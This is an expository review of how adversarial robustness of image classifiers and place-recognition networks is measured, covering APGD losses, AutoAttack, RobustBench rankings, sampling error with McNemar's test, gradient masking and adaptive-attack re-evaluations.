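Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) give an example of such a failure in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They ran untargeted APGD for 100 iterations on 19 CIFAR-10 models. The CW loss was stronger than the DLR loss on 16 of them, usually by less than a percentage point. But on a model by Jin and Rinard, whose logits are close to zero, accuracy was 47.78% under CW and 21.33% under DLR. Relying on CW alone would have overstated that model's robust accuracy by at least 26 points.

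Unlike CW, the MM attack fixes the target for a whole run, which may prevent some of these failures. In Croce and Hein's tests, the defences on which CW did badly were also among those where targeted attacks gained most over restarts. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Schwinn and colleagues tried a targeted plain margin on Jin and Rinard's model, so it remains a reasonable guess that fixing the target helps. For now, the plain margin is a good choice for adversarially trained networks, and DLR is safer when the evaluator knows little about the defence.

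The experiment with seven losses also seems to contradict Xie and colleagues. A targeted version of the probability margin broke 47 fewer images than the plain margin, whereas in Xie and colleagues' tests the probability margin always did better. The targets may explain the difference. If the target's probability is tiny, the gradient of p_t − p_y mostly lowers p_y and hardly raises p_t. Xie and colleagues' results for pairs of attacks suggest that the loss matters little in targeted runs. When they combined PMA with targeted APGD on ten CIFAR-10 models, switching the targeted attack's loss between DLR, the plain margin and the probability margin changed the result by at most 0.06 points.

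### Varying the target with noise

Schwinn and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of attacking several target classes from a single run. They noticed that untargeted attacks mostly swap the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. Their loss, Jitter, divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies them by 10 and turns them into probabilities. It then adds random noise to each probability and measures the distance from a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The noise makes the attack favour different wrong classes at different steps.

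Jitter was stronger than CE, CW and DLR on all 19 models, typically beating the best of them by about half a point. On Jin and Rinard's model it reduced robust accuracy to 7.54%, nearly 14 points below DLR's result. Rescaling alone lowered the CE attack's result from 52.34% to 18.29%, so most of Jitter's gain over CE on this model comes from rescaling rather than noise.

All the losses had the same number of iterations in this comparison, but only Jitter was tuned. Schwinn and colleagues chose its noise level separately for each model by trying five values on 100 images, while the other losses had no setting to tune. Jitter also doesn't replace targeted attacks. On the network of Carmon and colleagues, it lowered accuracy to 60.08%, compared with 60.88% for untargeted DLR, but Croce and Hein had already reached 59.54% with APGD-DLR-T.

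### Starting points and the allocation of effort

An attack can also save computation by choosing better starting points or by giving up on images it is unlikely to break. Adaptive Auto Attack, published in 2022, does both. At 100 iterations, Xie and colleagues found it between 0.5 and 1.4 points weaker than PMA on five CIFAR-10 models. They list two more models, but those rows contain identical figures for Adaptive Auto Attack and ACG, which looks like a copying error. The test somewhat disadvantages an attack that shifts computation between images, because a cap of 100 iterations leaves little room to do so.

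The same comparison includes ACG, the conjugate-gradient attack that Yamamura and colleagues found stronger than APGD. On the five models, ACG was slightly weaker than APGD with the CW loss. Its advantage may not extend to newer networks, although Xie and colleagues don't describe the settings they used for ACG.

Splitting a small iteration budget across restarts weakens an attack. When Xie and colleagues divided PMA's 100 iterations into five runs of 20, accuracy under attack rose from 67.72% to 68.18% on one CIFAR-10 model, and it also rose on the other five models they tested.

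*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reduces computation by stopping a PGD run once it starts to repeat itself. With a fixed step size and no momentum, PGD's next point depends only on its current one, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever and can be stopped without losing anything. This rule does not carry over directly to APGD, whose next point also depends on its previous move and its current step size.

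*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) instead lets the search leave the allowed set temporarily, much as ℓ1-APGD does with its enlarged budgets.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), by Liu and colleagues, is among the newest attacks, from May 2026. It has the same objective as PMA and also begins by lowering p_y. Later stages divide the probability margin by a difference of two probabilities, which resembles DLR. In the second stage, that difference is zero until the image is misclassified, so only a tiny constant remains in the denominator and SDM moves in the same direction as an attack on the plain PM loss. Liu and colleagues report that SDM is stronger than earlier attacks and makes better use of compute. Because SDM and PMA are so similar, the most informative comparison would be between them at the same number of iterations.

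### How far to trust the comparisons

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that many tests of attacks use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. The main comparisons above avoid the worst of these problems. PMA and Jitter ran for the same number of iterations as untargeted APGD-DLR, and MM3 ran for fewer.

The choice of models is a bigger weakness. Nearly all of them are adversarially trained, and many come from the top of a leaderboard that already uses AutoAttack, so APGD-DLR-T is unlikely to fail badly on them. Testing on these networks favours attacks that make small gains and gives little evidence about rare large errors.

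These errors still occur. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), iterative attacks with the CE loss, including APGD, did not reduce the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small network, to zero even at ε = 255/255. At that budget the attacker may replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack failed. The paper attributes this failure to gradient masking. Networks like this one would be a better test of whether PMA can replace APGD-DLR-T.

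### Whether a few tenths of a point change the ranking

If a stronger attack lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In Xie and colleagues' results, PMA ranks the models for each dataset in the same order as AutoAttack. Untargeted APGD-DLR reverses the order of three pairs among the ten CIFAR-10 models, and APGD-CE moves the third-ranked model to first place.

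That third-ranked model, by Bai and colleagues, mixes the outputs of more than one classifier. When Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks, the model's accuracy fell from 68.06% under AutoAttack to 67.07%, and it dropped from third place to fifth. None of the other nine models lost more than 0.18 points. An average gain of a few tenths of a point can therefore hide a much larger change for a single defence, and unusual designs seem the most likely to be affected.

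### What a replacement would cost

Changing the standard attack would make new results hard to compare with old ones. On CIFAR-10, replacing untargeted APGD-DLR with PMA lowers accuracy by 1.1 points on average. Seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 list are smaller than that. A new defence could therefore appear worse than an older one just because it was tested with a stronger attack.

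If the older figure comes from AutoAttack, the error is smaller and usually goes the other way. PMA mostly leaves slightly higher accuracy than AutoAttack, so the new defence would look up to about 0.4 points too good, which is still enough to change its rank on a crowded leaderboard.

Evaluators can fix this by running the new attack on the old models, which takes little compute because PMA is fast. But they can only do so if the developers have published the weights; otherwise, the old figure is the only one available. It makes more sense to keep AutoAttack as the common reference and report a newer attack alongside it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) also recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. Counting an image as robust only if the model withstands both AutoAttack and the newer attack on it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy,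 and the AutoAttack figure remains comparable with those in earlier papers.

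## Why defences are ranked with one common attack

The developers of a defence usually test it themselves, and a stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy they can publish. They therefore have little incentive to search for the loss, step size and number of restarts that work best against their own network. Even careful developers may stop too soon, because a failed attack doesn't show whether a better one would have succeeded. When two papers report different robust accuracies, the difference may come from the networks, the attacks or both, and readers usually can't tell which.

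Croce and Hein offer a more charitable explanation for poor evaluations. They found that even teams that tried to follow published guidelines could get the measurement wrong, and they blame the lack of a reliable test that needs no tuning for each new defence. The remedy for both problems is to run one strong attack with fixed settings on every defence. Developers then don't choose the attack, and anyone who has the network's weights can repeat the measurement. This is also practical, since AutoAttack takes about as much computation as the developers of the defences in Croce and Hein's study had used on average.

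Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, so developers are still free to add attacks of their own.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's results with the figures in the original papers to find out how much the choice of attack had mattered. They used the developers' own networks where available and otherwise retrained the networks with the developers' code. Some developers did not reply or could not supply a network or code, so the sample over-represents teams that share their work.

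Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In all nine tests on randomised defences, a version of AutoAttack adapted to them also gave lower robust accuracy than the published figures, by more than 10 points in seven tests.

The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, whose published figure was 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. The developers used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 iterations per image. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack use at most 1,900 iterations, and Square Attack adds 5,000 queries. Developers can therefore test their own defence properly, but this team used far more computation than AutoAttack to get nearly the same result.

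The errors in the published figures varied widely. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the median drop was about 4 points. Sixteen networks changed by less than 6 points, while the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40. Some developers had tested on only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of a point or two but not a difference of 20.

Errors this uneven change the ranking. Zhang and Xu's network had the highest published figure of the 25 but is 17th under AutoAttack. The ordinary adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues moves up from 17th to 10th. Five of the eight networks with the highest published figures were less robust than it under AutoAttack.

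### A common attack also has to be strong

The table shows how five of these networks compare under different measurements. Pang and colleagues trained the last one without adversarial training.

| Network | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR-T | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
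| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang (second network) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The networks are listed in the order AutoAttack ranks them, and APGD-DLR-T ranks them the same way. Ranking by published figures instead moves the networks of Zhang and Xu and of Wang and Zhang above the two adversarially trained networks that AutoAttack ranks highest. APGD-CE gives an even worse ranking, with the network that has no robustness first and Mądry and colleagues' network last.

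The five networks are a small, deliberately mixed selection, but the same thing happens with all 25, which form 300 pairs. The published figures order 96 of these pairs differently from AutoAttack, while APGD-CE orders 116 differently and APGD-DLR-T only three. In each of those three pairs, the two networks are within 0.75 points of each other under AutoAttack. APGD-DLR-T agrees with AutoAttack partly because it is one of the attacks in AutoAttack and finds most of its adversarial examples, but APGD-CE is also in AutoAttack and agrees with it far less often.

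Using the same weak attack on every defence can therefore give a worse ranking than a mixture of attacks chosen by the developers. At least some of the developers had used something better than the CE loss on their own network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, an earlier leaderboard that ranked defences with RayS. This attack uses only the network's final decision. RayS was among the best attacks of its kind, but its robustness figures still tended to be higher than those the developers had published.

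### When upper bounds give the right order

Upper bounds on robust accuracy do not always rank models correctly. Let r be a network's true robust accuracy on the test images, and let e be the share of images that are vulnerable but that the attack failed to break. The measured figure is m = r + e. For two networks A and B, the measured gap is

m_A − m_B = (r_A − r_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If the attack misses the same share of images on both networks, the last bracket is zero, and both the order and the size of the gap are correct. If the shares differ, the order is still correct as long as the difference is smaller than the true gap. This is always the case when each share is smaller than the gap.

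APGD-CE fails this condition badly. Compared with AutoAttack, its figures in the table are 2.2 points too high for Carmon and colleagues' network, 0.7 for Mądry and colleagues', and 35, 43 and 89 for the other three. The first two networks are about 15 points apart, so APGD-CE orders them correctly, but it can't reliably compare either with the other three. APGD-DLR-T's largest error on the five networks is 2.8 points, and the smallest gap between adjacent networks in the ranking is 7.6, so it orders all five correctly.

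The true values of r and e are normally unknown, but the formula still gives a practical rule for checking a ranking. If A leads B by a measured gap g, B can be more robust only if the attack's error on A is larger than g, because errors are never negative. To overturn AutoAttack's order for the first two networks in the table, someone would have to find adversarial examples against Carmon and colleagues' network for at least 1,549 more of the 10,000 images. Anyone who doubts a ranking should therefore attack the leading network harder, since a stronger attack on the trailing network can only widen the gap.

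One of the three pairs that APGD-DLR-T ranks in the wrong order illustrates the rule. The attack puts Kim and Wang's network 0.97 points ahead of one by Jang and colleagues, at 35.93% to 34.96%. The other attacks in AutoAttack lower the figure for Kim and Wang's network by 1.71 points and the figure for Jang and colleagues' network by only 0.01, which reverses the order.

Errors also tend to collect at the top of a ranking, because a network gets a high score when the attack fails badly on it. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, the four with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE all have less than 37% accuracy under AutoAttack. The top entries of any ranking therefore deserve the most suspicion, particularly if they use an unusual defence.

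### RobustBench

RobustBench is the best-known ranking of this kind. Croce and colleagues set it up with separate lists for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with a fixed perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each network themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

The rankings exclude some defences. A network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, which rules out, for example, defences that round the input to a few coarse levels. It must be deterministic, because robust accuracy needs a different definition when a network's decision can change between runs. It also must not solve an optimisation problem to classify each input, because computing gradients through it is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these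 rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

Developers must also have a public paper describing the method and must share the network's weights, though not necessarily publicly. Without the weights, a network can get a temporary entry if its developers have run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers mark such entries as unverified and may remove them later.

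The restrictions are meant to keep the attack's errors small and similar across entries, which is necessary for a valid ranking. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, because a good defence of an excluded type cannot appear on it. They consider reliable figures more important than accepting every defence, and say they will lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

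The main alternative is to have experts design an adaptive attack for each defence. On its website, RobustBench calls such evaluations great but "very time-consuming", and argues that nobody can standardise them. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers to attack the defences it listed, but Croce and colleagues report that submissions were too infrequent to give a full picture of the field. Using a fixed attack at least provides a robustness figure for every defence listed.

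Developers can run a fixed test as often as they like while they work on a defence. If they keep the version that scores best, they may select for failures of the attack as well as for robustness, even unintentionally. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to attack the listed networks with other methods. If anyone finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column for the best known value.

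They also added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. They based it on a network by Xiao and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. The warning only compares the four attacks with one another, so it can't detect a failure they all share.

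The separate column makes the ranking fairer. In late 2020, RobustBench showed only one figure per network and used the developers' own result if it was lower than AutoAttack's. The sixth-placed network had 57.20% under AutoAttack, but the site listed it at 57.14%, the figure from its own paper. This put it level with the seventh network, which had 57.14% under AutoAttack and no lower result from its developers. The sixth network's team lost its lead because it had tested its defence more thoroughly. With two columns, readers can compare networks under the same attack and still see the tightest bound for each.

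The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose quickly at first. By late 2020, Carmon and colleagues' network was fifth with 59.53%, and the leader had 65.87%. The 2021 version of the *RobustBench* paper lists the top three networks at 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The developers of these networks had also run MultiTargeted, which lowered the three figures by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. Progress then slowed. The third of the leading networks that Xie and colleagues tested for their 2024 paper had 68.06%.

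A network's rank also depends on more than its training method. On the late-2020 list, Adversarial Weight Perturbation appears in fourth place, at 60.04%, and in tenth, at 56.17%. The higher entry used additional training images, and the two networks differ in size. RobustBench lists the architecture and any extra data for each entry, and a fair comparison of two training methods has to hold both constant.

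Researchers also use the leaderboard to select networks for other experiments. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied attackers who do not know the target's weights and craft adversarial examples on a substitute network. They ordered 71 CIFAR-10 and 21 ImageNet networks from RobustBench by accuracy under AutoAttack, then used the worst, median and best of each group as substitutes. The substitute's robustness made little difference, so an error of a few points in the ranking would hardly have affected the study, though it would matter far more to a developer who claims first place by half a point.

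### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack measures robust accuracy on a limited number of images. If a network's robust accuracy is p on all images of a certain kind, the result on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

For p = 60%, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.55 points with 1,000. The usual 95% range extends about twice as far in each direction, or roughly ±1 and ±3 points. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet. RobustBench uses 5,000, as Fenaux and colleagues note. This reduces the standard error at 60% to about 0.7 points.

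Sampling error matters only for conclusions about new images. If one network withstands the attack on 6,000 of the 10,000 test images and another on 5,900, the first did better on that test set, but it might not do better on another 10,000 images of the same kind.

If the two figures came from separate random samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.69 points. A one-point gap would then be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. On the late-2020 leaderboard, the seven networks in places 14 to 20 are within 0.88 points of each other, so their totals alone are weak evidence of which is best.

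But evaluators normally test both networks on the same images, and this allows a much sharper comparison. Some images are easy to attack on almost any network and others are hard. If a sample contains many easy ones, both figures fall together, and the difference between them changes much less. Let n_A be the number of images on which only network A withstands the attack, and n_B the number on which only B does. Then

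difference = (n_A − n_B) / n

standard error ≈ √( n_A + n_B − (n_A − n_B)² / n ) / n

Images on which both networks succeed or both fail do not affect the difference. Suppose the two networks above have the same outcome on 9,400 of the 10,000 images, and the other 600 split 350 to 250. The difference is still one point, but its standard error is now 0.24 points, so the difference is about four standard errors.

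McNemar's test is the usual significance test for such data. It calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each of the 600 images were equally likely to favour either network. For a split of 350 to 250, that probability is less than 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 images and a split of 35 to 25, the difference would also be one point, but the probability would be about 1 in 4.

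The paired comparison becomes more precise as the networks agree on more images. If their outcomes were statistically independent, they would disagree on about 4,800 of the 10,000 images, and the paired standard error would be 0.69 points, the same as for separate samples.

A paired test needs the result for each image, which a leaderboard of totals does not provide. RobustBench partly solves this because Croce and colleagues also distribute the weights of more than 80 of the networks, so others can rerun the attack and record each result. The test still compares only measured robustness. If the attack misses adversarial examples far more often on one network than on the other, the test will give the wrong order with high statistical confidence.

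### A common attack for place recognition

Outside image classification, there is often no standard ensemble, so researchers have to build their own common attack. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, did this for networks that identify where a photograph was taken. Each network turns a photograph into a descriptor, a vector scaled to length 1, and finds the nearest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. They measured top-1 recall, the share of photographs for which the nearest database image shows the right place.

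There are no class logits here, so neither the CE loss nor the DLR loss applies directly. Kira and colleagues instead maximise a difference between distances:

s = 0.1 + (distance to the nearest correct image) − (distance to the nearest of five wrong images)

The five wrong images are the ones closest to the photograph before the attack. The score is similar to the CW loss, with distances in place of logits. Kira and colleagues use the raw score because a common alternative, which replaces negative values of s with zero, would have zero gradient whenever the network is confidently right.

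Their main attack, rank-APGD, takes 100 steps. It halves the step size for a photograph when its best score has not improved for 25 steps, a quarter of the run. It is simpler than the original APGD because it leaves out the momentum, the uneven checkpoints and the return to the best point after each halving.

They used it to compare two ways of making an existing network robust. One is plain adversarial training. The other, their own method, also penalises the network if the descriptor of an attacked photograph moves away from the one that the original network gave to the unaltered photograph. They applied both methods to two published networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which lose almost all of their recall even at a budget of 1/255. These are the averages over four test datasets for SuperVLAD:

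| Training | Recall without attack | Recall at 2/255 | Recall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Kira and colleagues' method | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

Kira and colleagues openly report that their own method has much higher recall on unaltered photographs than plain adversarial training but is clearly less robust at 4/255. A common attack makes such a result hard to hide, whereas developers who tuned a separate attack for each method could have produced a more flattering comparison.

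The study also shows how much a paired test can help. Kira and colleagues attacked at most 1,000 photographs per dataset, because a 20-step attack on every photograph in their largest test set takes about 6.6 hours for each network and budget. On the smallest dataset, which has only 607 photographs, the two versions of BoQ had 27.8% and 23.6% recall at 4/255. If these results came from separate samples, they would differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. McNemar's test, which pairs the results for each photograph, gave a p-value of at most 0.003.

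They added four checks for gradient masking, all on the SuperVLAD version of their own method:

- The 100-step attack and a simpler 20-step PGD attack gave results within 0.4 points of each other on every dataset at 4/255.
- On one dataset, using five times as many steps or three restarts did not change recall at all.
- Recall fell to zero at a budget of about 32/255.
- Recall never rose as the budget grew.

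These checks are useful, but all the attacks maximise the same score, so their agreement cannot reveal a fault in that score. Similarly, the CE attacks on the network of Atzmon and colleagues agreed on a figure that was far too high. An attack that does not use gradients would be a more independent check, but Kira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one.

They also ran the masking checks only on their own method, not on the plain adversarial training they compare it with. At 4/255, plain adversarial training leads, and further attacks on their method could only increase its deficit. That ranking could be wrong only if the attack had missed many more adversarial examples on the plainly trained network than on theirs. The checks are more relevant at 2/255, where their method is ahead on some datasets, but two of its three significant leads at that budget are on BoQ, for which they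 ran no checks.

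## Defences on which a fixed attack gives the wrong figure

APGD's errors are usually small on adversarially trained networks. The large ones come mostly from models whose gradients mislead the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) divides such gradients into three types, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also defines. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because part of the model is not differentiable. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model contains randomness. Exploding and vanishing gradients often occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Each type needs a different change to the attack.

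### Discontinuous models

K-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues, replaces a network's ReLU units with a function that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and a layer computes 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0, it passes on 5.0, 3.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle values, the layer passes on 5.0, 0, 3.1 and 0, which is a very different input for the next layer. The gradient describes the network only while the same units have the k largest values, so it does not reflect these jumps.

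The network labels 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-CE reduced robust accuracy to 39.99%, APGD-DLR-T to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, to 20.44%. The AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 18.50%. They then ran Square Attack on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of 5,000 queries and one run, and robust accuracy fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack's figure was more than twice as high, and chance cannot explain the difference, since the standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.2 points.

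This is also the only CIFAR or ImageNet network in the comparison on which attacking several target classes did worse than restarting the untargeted attack, which left 31.27% accuracy. This is possibly because a restart moves the search to a region where other values win, whereas a new target class relies on the same uninformative gradients, though the difference is only about one percentage point.

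### Randomised models

Some defences add noise to the image, transform it at random or randomise the network's internal state. The gradient from a single pass then reflects one random draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over K passes at the same point:

g(x) = (1/K) · Σ_j ∇L( f_j(x), y )

Here f_j is the model with its j-th random draw. Suppose one entry of the gradient is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single pass gives the correct sign only 63% of the time. The average of 20 passes has a standard deviation of 0.67 and gives the correct sign 93% of the time. Under ℓ∞, APGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so averaging makes a large difference, but each iteration takes 20 times as much computation.

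AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, usually called AutoAttack-rand, which sets K to 20. Croce and Hein left out FAB because it returns points on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the misclassification. The CE loss did slightly better than DLR on these models because it keeps pushing points past the boundary. In their own tests they also ran Square Attack, accepting a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 passes. The version that other researchers normally run contains only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR, so it lacks APGD-DLR-T, the most reliable attack in the standard ensemble.

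### Models that clean the input

Purification defences try to remove the adversarial change before the network classifies the image. ME-Net (Yang et al., 2019) reconstructs each image with matrix estimation, which fills in missing entries of a matrix. With adversarial training, its published robust accuracy was 52.8% at ε = 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced this to 26.3%. Without adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced it from 40.8% to 18.2%.

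The JEM models of Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) are classifiers that also model how likely an image is. Before classifying, they can take a number of random sampling steps that move the image towards a more likely one. The number in each model's name is the number of steps. These are the results at ε = 8/255:

| Model | Unaltered images | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
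| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Ten sampling steps add less than four points of robustness under AutoAttack, compared with almost 28 in the published figures, which Croce and Hein had to estimate from values at other budgets. They attacked JEM-0, where randomness matters little, and gave the same altered images to the other two models, so the attack didn't take the sampling steps into account. An attack that did could only lower those two models' robustness figures.

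Newer purification defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model and classifies the result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack-rand of 71.29% for DiffPure, a 2022 defence, and 70.47% for a 2023 defence by Lee and Kim. These figures are close to those of the best adversarially trained networks, but they deserve less trust. The attacker has to find a useful gradient through a long, random chain of network evaluations, so two of the three types of misleading gradient can occur together. A fixed attack with 20 passes per step may well be too weak to find a useful gradient under these conditions.

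Other defences adapt the network or the input at test time by solving a small optimisation problem. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and others re-examined such defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as having broken nine defences.

### The case for adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker might replace a discontinuous layer with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or choose a loss that targets the defence's weakest component. The main argument for adaptive attacks is their record of success, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and circumvented all seven. Tramèr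 and colleagues then broke thirteen more.

Attackers may choose defences that look weak, so these numbers don't give the failure rate for defences in general. The study by Athalye and colleagues is more informative about that rate because it examined the defences at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without a proof, to have white-box security.

Carlini, Athalye and others published widely used evaluation guidelines in 2019, but unreliable evaluations continued. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defence, which is a direct objection to relying on any fixed test.

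### A high AutoAttack score that did not hold

AutoAttack can give the wrong figure even when developers use the version intended for their type of model, as one defence shows. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a classifier that receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They also trained a small classifier on each intermediate layer of the network, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected.

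A rule called CrossMax combines these classifiers. It shifts each classifier's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores across the classifiers so that the highest is zero. A class's final score is the third-highest of its shifted scores, so one or two fooled classifiers can't decide the outcome.

A combination of three such models, without adversarial training, had about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack-rand at ε = 8/255. These figures would have placed it third on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and first on its CIFAR-100 list. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed that large changes optimised against the model looked like the target class to a person, and took this as further evidence of robustness.

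On CIFAR-100, the attacks had reduced accuracy to 37.32% by the end of the run, but the reported figure is 48.16%. The higher figure probably comes from classifying the altered images again, when some that had fooled the randomised model no longer did. If so, many of the images that fooled the model were only just over the decision boundary.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single models with the developers' public code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. The table gives averages over ten runs:

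| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more EoT passes and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD-CE on a version without CrossMax, with EoT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Best of PGD and APGD for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

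The most important change was to replace CrossMax with a plain average of the classifiers' scores, attack that version and test the altered images on the original model. Under CrossMax, a class's score depends on whichever classifier ranks third, and that classifier changes during the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, describing it as a game of cat and mouse for the attacker, but making the search harder does not remove the adversarial examples. With a plain average, every classifier contributes to the gradient at every step.

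APGD worked well once it had a suitable model to attack and enough EoT passes. On CIFAR-10 it reduced robust accuracy to 16.4%, compared with 61.8% for AutoAttack. The error therefore came from what AutoAttack optimised and how few gradients it averaged, and a better step-size rule would not have fixed either problem.

Two existing tests could have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss along two directions around an image and found large spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the model's random draws. They also ran a unit test, proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues, that retrains the network's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the original attack finds it. The attack succeeded on only 60% of the images.

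The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The code ran up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the table above comes from their corrected version.

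Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound only if the altered images are within the threat model. A bug that puts them outside it makes a defence look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the usual error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. Custom code needs this check more than AutoAttack does, because far fewer people have used it.

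Some disagreement remains. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under a correctly bounded adaptive attack. He also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of classes, and they mostly chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images are little evidence, but if such cases are common, the threat model includes changes that alter what the picture shows. Still, Fort's figure is less than half the 48% measured with AutoAttack.

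### When the attack becomes a target

A fixed attack is public, so developers can design a defence around it. The DLR loss blocks the crudest method, enlarging the logits until APGD-CE fails, but others remain. For example, a developer who knows that AutoAttack-rand averages 20 gradients can add enough randomness to make 20 too few. On the self-ensemble, Zhang and colleagues found that using enough passes was crucial, but that using more than 100 gave no consistent gain.

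Developers can also do this unintentionally. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used APGD-CE and APGD-DLR-T for quick tests during development, and chose the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy under them. They ran AutoAttack-rand only at the end, without tuning against it, and considered gradient masking very unlikely. But the two sets of attacks use the same search rule and closely related losses, so a setting that makes one fail may well make the other fail too.

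This objection is weaker against AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is all that Croce and Hein claimed it to be. If a defence fails AutoAttack, it is not robust and nobody needs to design an attack for it, but a defence that passes still needs further testing.

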